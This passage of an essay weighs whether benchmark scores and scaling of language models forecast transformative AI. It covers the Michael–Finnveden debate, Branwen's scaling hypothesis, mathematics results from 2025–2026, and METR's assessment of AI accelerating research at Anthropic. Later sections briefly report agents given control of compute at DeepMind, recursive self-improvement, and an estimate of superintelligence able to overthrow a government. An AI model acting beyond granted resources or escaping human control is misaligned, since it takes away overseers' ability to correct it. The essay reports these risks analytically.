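BoolQ appears twice, which suggests a quick sorting rather than a careful audit. Michael also warned that high agreement can be an artefact. Designers often get it by discarding the questions on which people disagree, but such cases still occur in practice. For CB, for example, Wang and colleagues used only the data on which annotators agreed more than 80% of the time.

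Michael allowed for exceptions where the test is very close to something a business needs. One was a GLUE task that asks whether two questions on the website Quora are duplicates. Models were already better than people at this when GLUE came out, but the team had missed it because it had not yet measured how well people did. Another was BoolQ, whose questions are real Google searches. Progress on it is probably somewhat representative of progress in answering yes-or-no searches, where users tolerate a lot of mistakes. These exceptions mean that Michael was objecting to tests that are far from a real job, and that a closer test could be informative.

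Finnveden thought the distance was often manageable. He split a job into subtasks and asked whether each seemed easier or harder than questions the model could already answer. Working out what a pronoun refers to is easier in a random sentence than in a WSC sentence, because WSC sentences were chosen to be ambiguous. A drive-through system mostly has to settle questions like whether the customer is asking for a cheeseburger. Finnveden admitted that dividing up a job is difficult, since one of the subtasks is to work out which subtask comes next, and that people are poor judges of what is hard for a language model. But he expected such errors to cancel out, since he was as likely to overrate the difficulty of benchmark questions as of any others.

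SuperGLUE's biases may not cancel out. Every question comes with its task already identified and a short list of permitted answers. This is rare in real work, so the benchmark is consistently too easy. But its designers also excluded tasks that BERT already did well on, which makes it consistently too hard. It isn't obvious which effect is larger, so there is little support for the guess that 90% on a benchmark means 99% elsewhere.

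### The Penn Treebank

Michael's best historical evidence was the Penn Treebank, one of the first large collections of English text with the grammar marked up. It consists mainly of *Wall Street Journal* articles from the 1980s. For each sentence, annotators drew a tree that shows which words belong together. The tree for "she saw the man with the telescope", for instance, shows whether she used the telescope or the man had it. Many researchers hoped that a program that could produce correct trees would be a solid foundation for understanding language, as they supposed grammar was in people.

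By 2020 the best programs made fewer errors on the Penn Treebank than its annotations were estimated to contain. That solved the dataset, but Michael thinks it did not solve syntax. The programs had learned to output trees but not how to use them, for example to work out how the two readings of the telescope sentence differ in meaning. Developers of later systems mostly stopped using trees and trained a neural network directly on the task they cared about. Researchers can train BERT to produce fairly accurate trees, yet models built on BERT often respond to grammar in the wrong ways when they make other decisions.

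Michael expected the same of SuperGLUE. He argued that when a benchmark saturates, researchers learn more about where it differs from the underlying problem than about whether they have solved that problem. He thought this had happened even to the grand challenges of AI. Turing proposed that a machine should pass for a person in conversation, and researchers lost interest in this test after finding that programs could pass it with tricks. The Winograd Schema Challenge was meant as a replacement, and programs then made rapid progress on that too. Finnveden joked that "gameable" was another word for "easy". Michael answered that the two are very different, because a program can pass a test without having all the abilities that people would use to pass it.

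This part of the argument applies to any benchmark, and it is a good reason not to assume that a program that does well on a test has solved the underlying problem. But the programs that solved the Penn Treebank could do nothing else because their developers had trained them only for that task. GPT-3's developers trained it to predict text and then tried it on dozens of tests, and Finnveden based his main reply on that difference.

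### What a prompt leaves out

GPT-3 was given too few examples of each task to learn the quirks of a single dataset. Any tricks it relied on must therefore have come from ordinary text and worked across many tasks. Finnveden argued that if a model learns enough of these tricks from predicting text to do well on every benchmark, it probably learns enough for other language tasks of similar difficulty.

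Michael agreed that GPT-3's solutions should be much more general than those of a fine-tuned model. But he questioned how the model gets from a few examples to what the user wants, since many different rules fit those examples. Suppose a landlord shows a new assistant two messages marked "urgent", about a burst pipe and a broken front-door lock, and one marked "not urgent", about a squeaky hinge. The next message is from a tenant who has smelled gas but thinks it has gone away. No example covers this, but the assistant will call it urgent because they understand why the landlord wants the messages sorted. According to Michael, people acquire this skill through a lifetime of working out what others mean, while GPT-3 has to treat the prompt as text found somewhere and predict how it continues.

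The two approaches often give the same answer, particularly when the task is to recall facts. Michael expected them to give different answers in unusual cases, and expected this to become a bigger problem as users demanded more of the models. He thought few-shot prompting had replaced the difficulty of assembling a representative training set with that of writing a representative prompt.

Finnveden thought there could be no fundamental obstacle. A model that perfectly predicted what people write would be a perfect model of the average person in its training data, so it ought to reach human performance on every task, though probably not go much beyond it. Michael replied that the data contain no such average person. Many different processes produce the text on the internet, and very few of them involve somebody reading instructions and a couple of examples, then doing the task. So even an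 ideal language model might be far from ideal at the task in the prompt. Developers could collect text in which people follow instructions, but he would call that controlled training on many tasks rather than language modelling.

Developers went on to do roughly this, training chat models further on examples of people's instructions and on ratings of the answers. Michael was right that predicting web text would not be enough to make a model do what users want. But by the end of the exchange, Finnveden had already agreed that no job would be automated by describing it to a model and adding ten examples. He expected developers to use fine-tuning, perhaps with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and treated few-shot scores only as evidence of how capable the underlying model was. His forecast has held up very well. His view of the scores also weakens Michael's objection considerably,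 since a test can show that a model has an ability even if the model needs further training before that ability is useful.

### Why right answers may not be enough for a job

Even a model that answers every question correctly may not be able to do a job. Michael's clearest example was a judge, who has to give reasons that are consistent with the rules, help to shape those rules and answer for the decision. He thought most jobs had similar requirements to a lesser extent. When a machine does the work, all the responsibility for mistakes falls on the people who build and run it, so they may insist on higher reliability than they would from an employee.

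Finnveden was not convinced, because people have automated a great deal over the past few centuries with machines that could not be held to account. He asked for an example outside criminal justice, and Michael offered journalism. A language model might write an article that readers can't distinguish from a reporter's, but a reporter also decides what is news, persuades sources to talk, judges which to trust and keeps promises about how to use what they say. Finnveden completely agreed that a scaled-up GPT-3 could not do this, even with a million times the computation. But he thought it would fail because it was less competent than a journalist, regardless of the rules on accountability.

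They also disagreed about how reliable a system needs to be. Finnveden thought that an error rate between 0.1% and 1% was fine for many purposes. Someone who orders something cheap every day would get the wrong item between once every three years and four times a year. People could check important emails before an AI assistant sent them. Michael pointed out that ordinary software already handles much of this routine work, through touch screens in restaurants and web pages for tracking parcels. His favourite example was Google Duplex, an elaborate system that imitates a human voice to book tables by telephone. Nobody would need it if restaurants adopted a sensible standard for online booking.

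The most technical disagreement was about customer service. A representative spends much of a call working in complicated and badly designed computer systems. A model that replaced the representative would have to choose the right actions in those systems at every turn of the conversation, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with each step. With 50 possible actions at each of five steps, there are more than 300 million sequences, whereas a BoolQ question has two possible answers. Finnveden thought that connecting a model to other software would take less than a year of engineering once the model could handle the ambiguities of language. Michael thought that somebody would first have to describe every system and company policy in one consistent interface, and that a web page might then serve the customer just as well, because ordinary software can use any interface that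 a model can.

This reflected a disagreement about what machine learning is for. Michael held that people can automate a task with traditional software once they can say exactly what they want, and that machine learning is useful mainly where mistakes don't matter much. Finnveden answered that machine learning only requires people to recognise success. Nobody can write down the rules for spotting a bird in a photograph, but networks learn to do it from examples. Michael accepted the example but asked whether a cartoon bird counts, or whether the customer needs to tell individual birds apart to count them. He saw an enormous gap between scoring 90% on a set of bird pictures and making money, and thought unforeseen questions like these made up much of it. Tasks that involve language raise more of these questions.

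### How these doubts have aged

Michael's doubts about long sequences of formal steps now look wrong. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the startup Physical Superintelligence on how its AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a previously open problem about quantum computers. The system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, then improved the result twice. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted the final version. A Lean proof is written in a formal language with no fixed list of possible answers, and Lean rejects it if even one step is invalid, which makes Lean much stricter than a company's booking software.

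Agents can also use software that nobody redesigned for them. By 2025 several benchmarks tested how well they browse the web and operate ordinary computer programs. This ability weakens the claim that traditional software could have used any interface a model can use.

But a mathematical conjecture states exactly what would count as success, and Lean can check whether a proof is correct. So the result is no evidence about Michael's other worry, that employers cannot fully say what they want and need someone who will handle unforeseen cases sensibly.

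Michael later worked on a test that comes closer to this. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives AI agents 240 freelance projects, such as product designs and data analyses, most of which clients had commissioned on online platforms. It argues, much as Michael did in 2020, that scores on other benchmarks gave limited insight into the automation of human work, even though models had made rapid progress on them. The team also ran into his problem of not being able to specify what people want. It first marked the work against detailed checklists, but an agent could satisfy a checklist and still fall short of professional standards. Human evaluators now judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result.

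The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects at launch, though later models have done far better. The launch result goes against another of Michael's guesses from 2020. He suspected that when people managed to turn a valuable task into a benchmark, they might find that the task was already automated, or that automating it didn't need huge advances in machine learning. Yet models far stronger than GPT-3 initially failed at nearly all of these 240 valuable tasks.

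Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require interaction with people, and made sure that each brief contains enough information to complete the work. These rules are sensible for a benchmark, but they exclude clients who haven't decided what they want and the need to answer for the result afterwards. Even a perfect score would therefore leave these two of Michael's doubts untested.

### How much a solved benchmark should change a forecast

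Near the end of the exchange, Finnveden stated his position more simply. If he learned that a model would get near-perfect scores on a certain benchmark in 2022, after seeing fewer than 100 examples, he would expect faster progress in AI than if the date were 2032. Learning this about dozens of benchmarks would change his forecast more than trivially. The same reasoning applies to any task, because success at one is some evidence about others, but benchmarks are the tasks for which people keep records.

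This is hard to deny, and Michael came close to conceding it. He expected SuperGLUE scores and the productivity gains from machine learning to keep rising together as the technology improved. But he saw no more connection between SuperGLUE scores and a sudden further jump in productivity than between Penn Treebank scores and such a jump. Yet if the same technical progress drives both scores and productivity, an early rise in the scores is at least weak evidence that the rest will come early too.

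How weak this evidence is depends on probabilities that neither of them estimated. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2040, and that models are twice as likely to beat dozens of benchmarks early if it arrives by then as if it doesn't. When models do beat the benchmarks early, the odds double from 1:4 to 2:4 and the chance rises to 33%. If early success is only 10% more likely, the chance rises to about 22%. Michael's arguments are reasons to think that the ratio between the two likelihoods is close to one. Counting benchmarks doesn't help much either, because one improvement in the underlying model can raise dozens of scores at once.

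Michael still expected big gains in productivity very soon, with recent advances in machine learning as a key part of them. He suggested that a lot of pretty transformative AI already existed and might double what a worker produces. But he doubted that a better model would be enough without a great deal of other work. He described this work as the last 10% of a usable system, which would need software design and detailed knowledge of the business. He also worried about scaling itself, because developers who collect ever more text may end up with ever worse text. Finnveden had assumed that better filtering could make training up to ten times cheaper, but probably not much more.

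Michael's combination of views was fairly ordinary in his field. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed 327 active language-processing researchers for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). Of those who took a side, 73% thought it plausible that automation by AI would change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and 57% saw recent large models as significant steps towards artificial general intelligence. Only 36% thought that text-only benchmarks could measure language understanding even in principle. 17% agreed that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in the field, although respondents had guessed on average that 47% would. The respondents were only about 5% of the researchers who qualified, and 58% of them came from the United States.

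About half of the respondents also expected that some important problems would require explicit representations of grammar or meaning, based on linguistic theory. Michael and colleagues found this surprising because it implied a reversal of the trend towards general-purpose networks with little built-in structure. That is a fairly favourable view of the methods behind large language models for someone who had called himself a sceptic about scaling.

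Neither of them seems to have returned to the argument directly. Finnveden's updated graph helps show whether the scores were predictable, but not what they mean for work. Michael went on making tests, and the bibliography dblp lists him as a co-author of GPQA (2023), a set of graduate-level questions meant to be hard to answer even with Google. By April 2025 he headed the Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab at the data company Scale AI, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Julian Michael* (2025).

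## The case that language models lead to transformative AI

Someone can think SuperGLUE scores are nearly worthless for forecasting and still expect language models to transform society. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI and statistics, came close to this position in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), which describes GPT-3 as a qualitative leap over GPT-2 that the standard language benchmarks had largely failed to show. Branwen expected much more progress, mainly because of what a network has to learn to predict text well.

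### What good prediction requires

Branwen measures prediction in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits per character. Learning how often each letter occurs cuts this to about 5, and learning to spell cuts it to 3 or 4, although the output is still gibberish. Sentences begin to make sense at around 2 bits, and people reach about 0.7.

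The later improvements are tiny by this measure but require much more knowledge. In one of Branwen's examples, Janelle eats ice cream because she likes sweet things. A model that gives "he" and "she" equal odds loses one bit on the pronoun, or less than 0.02 bits per character over the sentence. A model that describes somebody as alive and, ten sentences later, as dead loses far less than that on average. So most of the difference between a fluent model and a person, including knowledge of cause and effect and of what other people want, lies in the last fraction of a bit. Branwen concluded that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction".

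Branwen calls this the pretraining thesis. Pretraining is a model's initial training on a mass of text. The scaling hypothesis is broader. Its strong form holds that once researchers have a network design that works at any size, they can simply train ever larger networks on more data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all that data.

Branwen thought the pretraining thesis logically impeccable but had never found it convincing. The thesis describes an ideal predictor without showing that training will produce one. Training might need more text than exists, or the network might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. Finnveden's appeal to a perfect predictor in the exchange with Michael has the same gap.

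GPT-3 made it seem practical to reach transformative AI through language models, because it had learned to pick up new tasks from a few examples without being trained to do so. *larger language models may disappoint you* objects that the enthusiasts' usual argument relies entirely on GPT-3 being smarter than GPT-2, which is weak evidence that the next step will also succeed.

Branwen's figures for that step also seem to contain a mistake. Branwen puts GPT-2's loss at 3.3 and GPT-3's at 1.73, a fall of about half, and projects that 1,000 times as much computation would reduce it to 1.24. But the 3.3 is in bits, while the other two figures use natural logarithms. In the same units, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 reduced it by only a quarter. Correcting this helps Branwen's case, because the projected fall is then proportionally slightly larger than the impressive one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

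### What developers added to prediction

Branwen borrowed the AI researcher Yann LeCun's comparison, in which learning from raw data is the cake, learning from labelled examples is the frosting, and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. Reinforcement learning has since become a much bigger part of training.

Pretraining still comes first and supplies broad knowledge. In reinforcement learning, the model then makes many attempts at a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This requires a reliable way to mark attempts, but no written solutions for the model to copy.

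The order matters because a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries on average has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. If it averages one success in a million tries, the chance is about 0.01%. In *Will scaling work?* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave this as a reason to expect reinforcement learning to work better on stronger models. He imagined a model's success rate on 500-line programming tasks rising from 1% to 10% and then 90%, after which developers would move on to 1,000-line tasks.

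Patel wrote that essay as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. The sceptic's best argument was that reinforcement learning could bring out abilities a model already had, but nobody had shown that it could add new ones. Without such a method, the sceptic calculated, developers would need about 100,000 times more text than they seemed to have. Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, along with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2040, and a 30% chance that the sceptic was right.

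Developers have also let models use more computation when they answer a question. A model can first write out intermediate steps, which lets it work longer on hard questions and abandon approaches that fail. With tools, it can run a program or send a proof to a checker and use the result in its next step. An agent repeats this cycle for hours or days.

These additions partly address the horizon-length problem in Cotra's model. A checker that accepts or rejects individual steps gives feedback long before a day-long task ends, though many kinds of work have no such checker.

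In the last stage, agents would do AI research and improve the methods that produced them. A milder version of this loop may already exist. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, think it plausible that models which reason at length are already producing better training data for their successors. They also think this data may relieve the shortage of text.

### The mathematics results of 2025 and 2026

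Mathematics suits this recipe unusually well because a computer can check an answer or a formal proof. When Epoch launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of its mathematics benchmark, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, September 2026). The model also solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

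On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) credits the discovery to work with Claude, the company's model. Alpöge guided the approach but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community certified it the next day, according to its *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

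Four days after Alpöge's release, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The exponent describes how the work of multiplying two large square tables of numbers grows with their size. Doubling the width of the tables multiplies the work by eight with the method taught in schools, which has an exponent of 3, and by about 4.8 with an exponent of 9/4. Decades of human work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers had expected the true value to be 2. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) explains that the faster method had come out in October and that outside researchers then proved it again independently. OpenAI's November paper showed that no method can do better.

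OpenAI had solved another of the Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. Genewein and colleagues describe the result as a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The system took 88 hours, according to Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026).

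In mathematics, these results largely answer the 2023 sceptic's worry, because the proofs weren't in any text the models could have memorised. Companies choose which successes to announce, so a list of solved problems doesn't show how often the systems fail. But the FrontierMath score comes from a fixed set of questions and shows the same rapid improvement.

Branwen anticipated some of this in 2022, when *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* suggested that automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden change because language models were getting good at code and at reasoning in steps. Other predictions in the essay did worse. Branwen expected large companies to be too frightened of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly, but ChatGPT appeared later that year. Branwen also expected models to naturally learn to keep learning if developers trained them continuously, and noted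 in 2025 that research still supported this but nobody was using it in practice.

### What the optimists now forecast

Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he thought AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of years away at most, and possibly a couple of months. He expects AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and considers 2027 plausible. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind. He pointed out that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers.

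Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). He defines this as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, expects AGI within two to three years, as The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). His definition is stricter and requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing whether a system that knows only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

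Neither milestone is the same as transformative AI. A system could match a typical person at thinking without being able to take over scientific research, as Karnofsky's definition requires, and even Hassabis's version might take years to raise economic growth. Legg and Hassabis can see models that the public can't, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also helped found one of the companies trying to build AGI.

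Some forecasters outside the companies expect even faster progress. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. The researcher Ege Erdil gives about 20%, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, an alignment researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, there will be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

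Erdil is the most cautious of these forecasters, and 20% within about two years is still a high probability for an event of this size. But all the short-timeline forecasts depend on AI progressing from problems that a computer can mark to work that a computer can't mark.

### From checkable problems to open-ended work

Deciding which conjectures are worth stating is different from proving them. The philosopher Toby Ord sees very little evidence that current systems can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Patel quotes Ord and replies that a system solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either.

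He also argues that AI research needs these abilities less than mathematics does. Mathematicians mostly care about a conjecture because the search for a proof may lead to new ideas. AI companies mostly want to know whether a new recipe makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and they can find out by trying it. Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, published in 2017. Many researchers had already worked on attention, its central component, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks somebody could have invented the whole design two years earlier. A tireless system that knew all the relevant papers might have done so.

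The example shows that the parts of an important discovery can be available for years before anyone combines them. It is weaker evidence that an automated search would have found the right combination with a reasonable amount of compute. Lean can check a step in a proof with little compute, but testing a training recipe requires training a model, and a recipe that helps small models may not help large ones.

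Relying on what companies can measure is also somewhat circular, because an automated researcher that keeps whatever raises a test score will produce models with higher test scores. If the tests leave out, for instance, the judgement a reporter needs to decide which sources to trust, faster research may do little to improve that judgement. Michael's objection to SuperGLUE therefore applies to automated AI research too, although the tests are now far harder and closer to real work.

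In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel concedes that models lack basic learning abilities and that this reduces their productivity. He thinks it is naive to assume that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. His forecast for every field by 2030 therefore depends on automated researchers developing the missing abilities. They might, but proofs in mathematics are only indirect evidence that they will.

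Some work may take too long to judge. One problem raised in Patel's interview with Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, is that verifying a conceptual breakthrough can take a century. That is too late to provide a reward for any training run, so developers would need an earlier signal of which ideas are good.

Epoch has also tested AI on a more ordinary kind of open-ended work, the jobs of its own staff. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that AI could "not yet" do these jobs. This is a small sample from one workplace. Still, GPT-6 Astra had nearly completed Epoch's hardest mathematics tier the month before, and it is striking that models could do this before they could take over the work of the people who had set up the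 benchmark.

The same newsletter reports that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. A run takes many connected decisions but ends in a clear win or loss. This fits the idea that the lack of a clear score is now a bigger obstacle than the length of a task, though two results are hardly enough to establish it.

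### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If AI research can be largely automated, this would add a second source of growth and strengthen the case for short timelines. Suppose the first doubling of some measure of capability takes a year, and the better models then do research twice as fast, so the next doubling takes six months. If this pattern continued, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into two years. Genewein and colleagues call such growth hyperbolic. They point out that in real, finite systems it normally runs into obstacles and flattens into an S-curve, and that nobody knows where this would happen for AI research.

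The most detailed evidence of a speed-up comes from METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic, the basis for the estimates by Cotra and by Lifland and colleagues described earlier. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.7, which agrees with the estimate by Lifland and colleagues.

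Both inputs are uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate of 1.9 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. When METR includes other developers' models, the estimate falls to 1.4, which would put the speed-up from AI at only about 1.3. METR says the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, so a doubled rate of progress on the index need not mean a doubled rate elsewhere.

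Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason, but the redactions mean readers have to rely on METR's judgement. METR took no payment from Anthropic, interviewed about 15 of its employees and examined internal data.

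Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company would meet if overall capabilities improved at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation was a plausible cause. Anthropic said in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

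Patel also cites figures on how much the companies rely on their own models. Anthropic reported that by August Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest tenth of users used about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer and more than $7,000 worth at the end of August. These figures show rapid adoption but don't measure how much faster the research went, since a researcher can spend seven times as much on agents without getting seven times as much done.

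Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), however, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although parts of the work were becoming automated. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computation and organisational investment.

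AI can do a lot of the work on a project without making the whole project much faster. If writing code takes 20% of the time and everything else stays the same, instant coding makes the project only 1.25 times as fast. The rest of the time might be spent waiting for experiments or deciding which ones to run.

By late November, Google DeepMind was letting agents make some of those decisions as well. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the development of its Gemini models, said that agents now controlled part of the lab's computing budget and used it to run experiments for the next model. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he still considered full self-improvement far away. In a *Financial Times* interview published two days later, he called self-improvement a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and in the release of four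 of them between 13 October and 18 November, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026).

The October report and the November interview are compatible. Self-improvement can be a major factor in a lab's gains while total progress stays on trend, for instance if other sources of improvement are becoming harder to find. The lab may also have sped up after it finished its report on Argon, the first of the four models. But the report deserves more weight until the lab publishes newer measurements, because it contains measurements of the rate of progress, while Kavukcuoglu gave a newspaper a general assessment.

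The evidence makes some acceleration at Anthropic likely, but its size is very uncertain, and the evidence doesn't establish that it will compound. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further, and notes that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until full self-improvement. But METR had only about a year of faster progress to examine, and it thought causes other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

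### Whether this still counts as scaling

The systems that produced the mathematics results are language models with a great deal added, so the results don't confirm any claim made in 2020 that a bigger GPT-3, trained only to predict text, would eventually do original research.

Few of the leading optimists claimed that text prediction alone would lead to transformative AI. In 2020 Branwen asked whether GPT-3 would start a race to build a model 100 times larger, trained partly on video and used as the core of an agent that learned thousands of tasks by reinforcement. In 2025 Branwen added a note answering, "Roughly, yes." Finnveden did not rely on text prediction alone either.

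Scale accounts for only about half of the growth in effective computation, and better algorithms for the rest. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computation per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Because these factors multiply, their shares are measured in logarithms, which gives algorithms about 45% of the growth. Under a higher estimate, that efficiency grows sixfold each year, their share is almost 60%.

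Branwen's account did better against the rival view it attributed to DeepMind in 2020. On that view, researchers would have to invent the components of intelligence one at a time, as if copying a brain module by module. Kavukcuoglu now says that DeepMind relies on a single general-purpose algorithm for both products and scientific work, instead of separate teams for specialised projects such as protein folding.

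Most respondents to the 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues did not think that scaling up existing methods would be enough. Their scepticism is also defensible, because success did require more than the methods of 2022. But developers mainly added rewards, longer reasoning and tools, not the explicit linguistic structure that many respondents had expected to matter.

What it takes for a model to keep learning on the job could still settle the argument either way. If training the same kind of network continuously is enough, as Branwen predicted, the broad version of the scaling hypothesis will have passed its hardest test so far. If a new kind of network is needed, the sceptics will have been right about an ability that most jobs require.

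## The case that language models will fall short

Critics disagree about which ability language models lack, and learning on the job is only one of several they name. Their claims also differ in scope. Some argue against scaling alone, meaning a bigger network trained on more text. Others doubt that any system with a language model at its core will reach human-level intelligence, whatever developers add to it. The successes of an agent that works for days with tools and a proof checker count against the second claim, but they can't refute the first, because the agent has much more than scale.

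### The limits of scaling alone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that there was virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to AGI. They pointed out that scaling laws predict a model's loss, but users care about what the model can do, and no law predicts which new abilities the next tenfold increase in scale will bring. If models mostly learn tasks that appear in their training data, progress will stop once the data includes every task it ever will. They leaned towards this view of how models learn but thought the evidence was incomplete.

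Narayanan and Kapoor also warned that a trend can end without any earlier sign that it will. Processor clock speeds rose for decades until manufacturers decided in the 2000s that further increases would cost too much. Aircraft stopped getting faster in the 1970s, mainly because fuel economy mattered more. Narayanan and Kapoor saw similar commercial pressure on language models, since GPT-4o cost a quarter as much to use as GPT-4 and was at least about as good. They thought scaling might continue for a couple more orders of magnitude or might already be over.

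Scaling did not end, since developers have kept spending much more on computation each year. The distinction between a model's loss and its abilities is sound, but the lack of a law that predicts abilities gives little reason to expect them to stop improving. It only makes confident extrapolation harder to justify. Narayanan and Kapoor based their case for a halt largely on the limited supply of data.

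### Whether developers are running out of text

Yann LeCun estimates in Sina's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) that a typical language model now trains on about 20 trillion tokens. That is nearly 70 times as many as GPT-3 trained on. LeCun puts almost all the public text on the internet at 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which would leave very little unused. In 2024, Epoch's researchers instead estimated the total at about 300 trillion, and expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032.

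The Chinchilla study makes it possible to say what these amounts allow. It found that a developer with a fixed amount of computation should use roughly 20 tokens for each parameter. Putting this into the usual approximation gives:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × (tokens / 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

A hundred times as much computation therefore needs ten times as much text. By this formula, 25 trillion tokens are enough for a training run of about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and 300 trillion are enough for about 3 × 10^28. The larger run is at the bottom of the range of computation that Finnveden gave for near-perfect benchmark scores.

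The sceptic in Patel's 2023 debate considered a far larger training run of 10^35 FLOP. It would need about 6 × 10^17 tokens, roughly 23,000 times the middle of LeCun's range and 2,000 times Epoch's estimate, and better data collection could not plausibly close that gap.

But the target was probably much too high. It was an estimate in the style of Epoch's Direct Approach, for text as long as a scientific paper, so it was an upper bound. At Finnveden's 2020 price, the training run would have cost about 4 × 10^17 dollars, thousands of times the world's annual output. Models have proved famous conjectures even though no developer has come close to a run of that size.

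Developers have three main answers to the data shortage: text that models write themselves, reinforcement learning, and media other than text. Narayanan and Kapoor thought developers used model-written text to fill particular gaps, for instance in mathematics, code or less common languages, but could not use it to replace human writing in bulk. Programs had become superhuman at Go by playing against themselves, but Narayanan and Kapoor expected self-play to work in few areas outside games, with code as a possible exception. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had told Patel the year before that he guessed data would not be a blocker.

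Both views have proved partly right. The biggest gains came in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, and these are roughly the areas where Narayanan and Kapoor thought self-improvement might work. But the gains there have been so large that a shortage of human-written text now seems much less likely to limit progress than it did in 2024.

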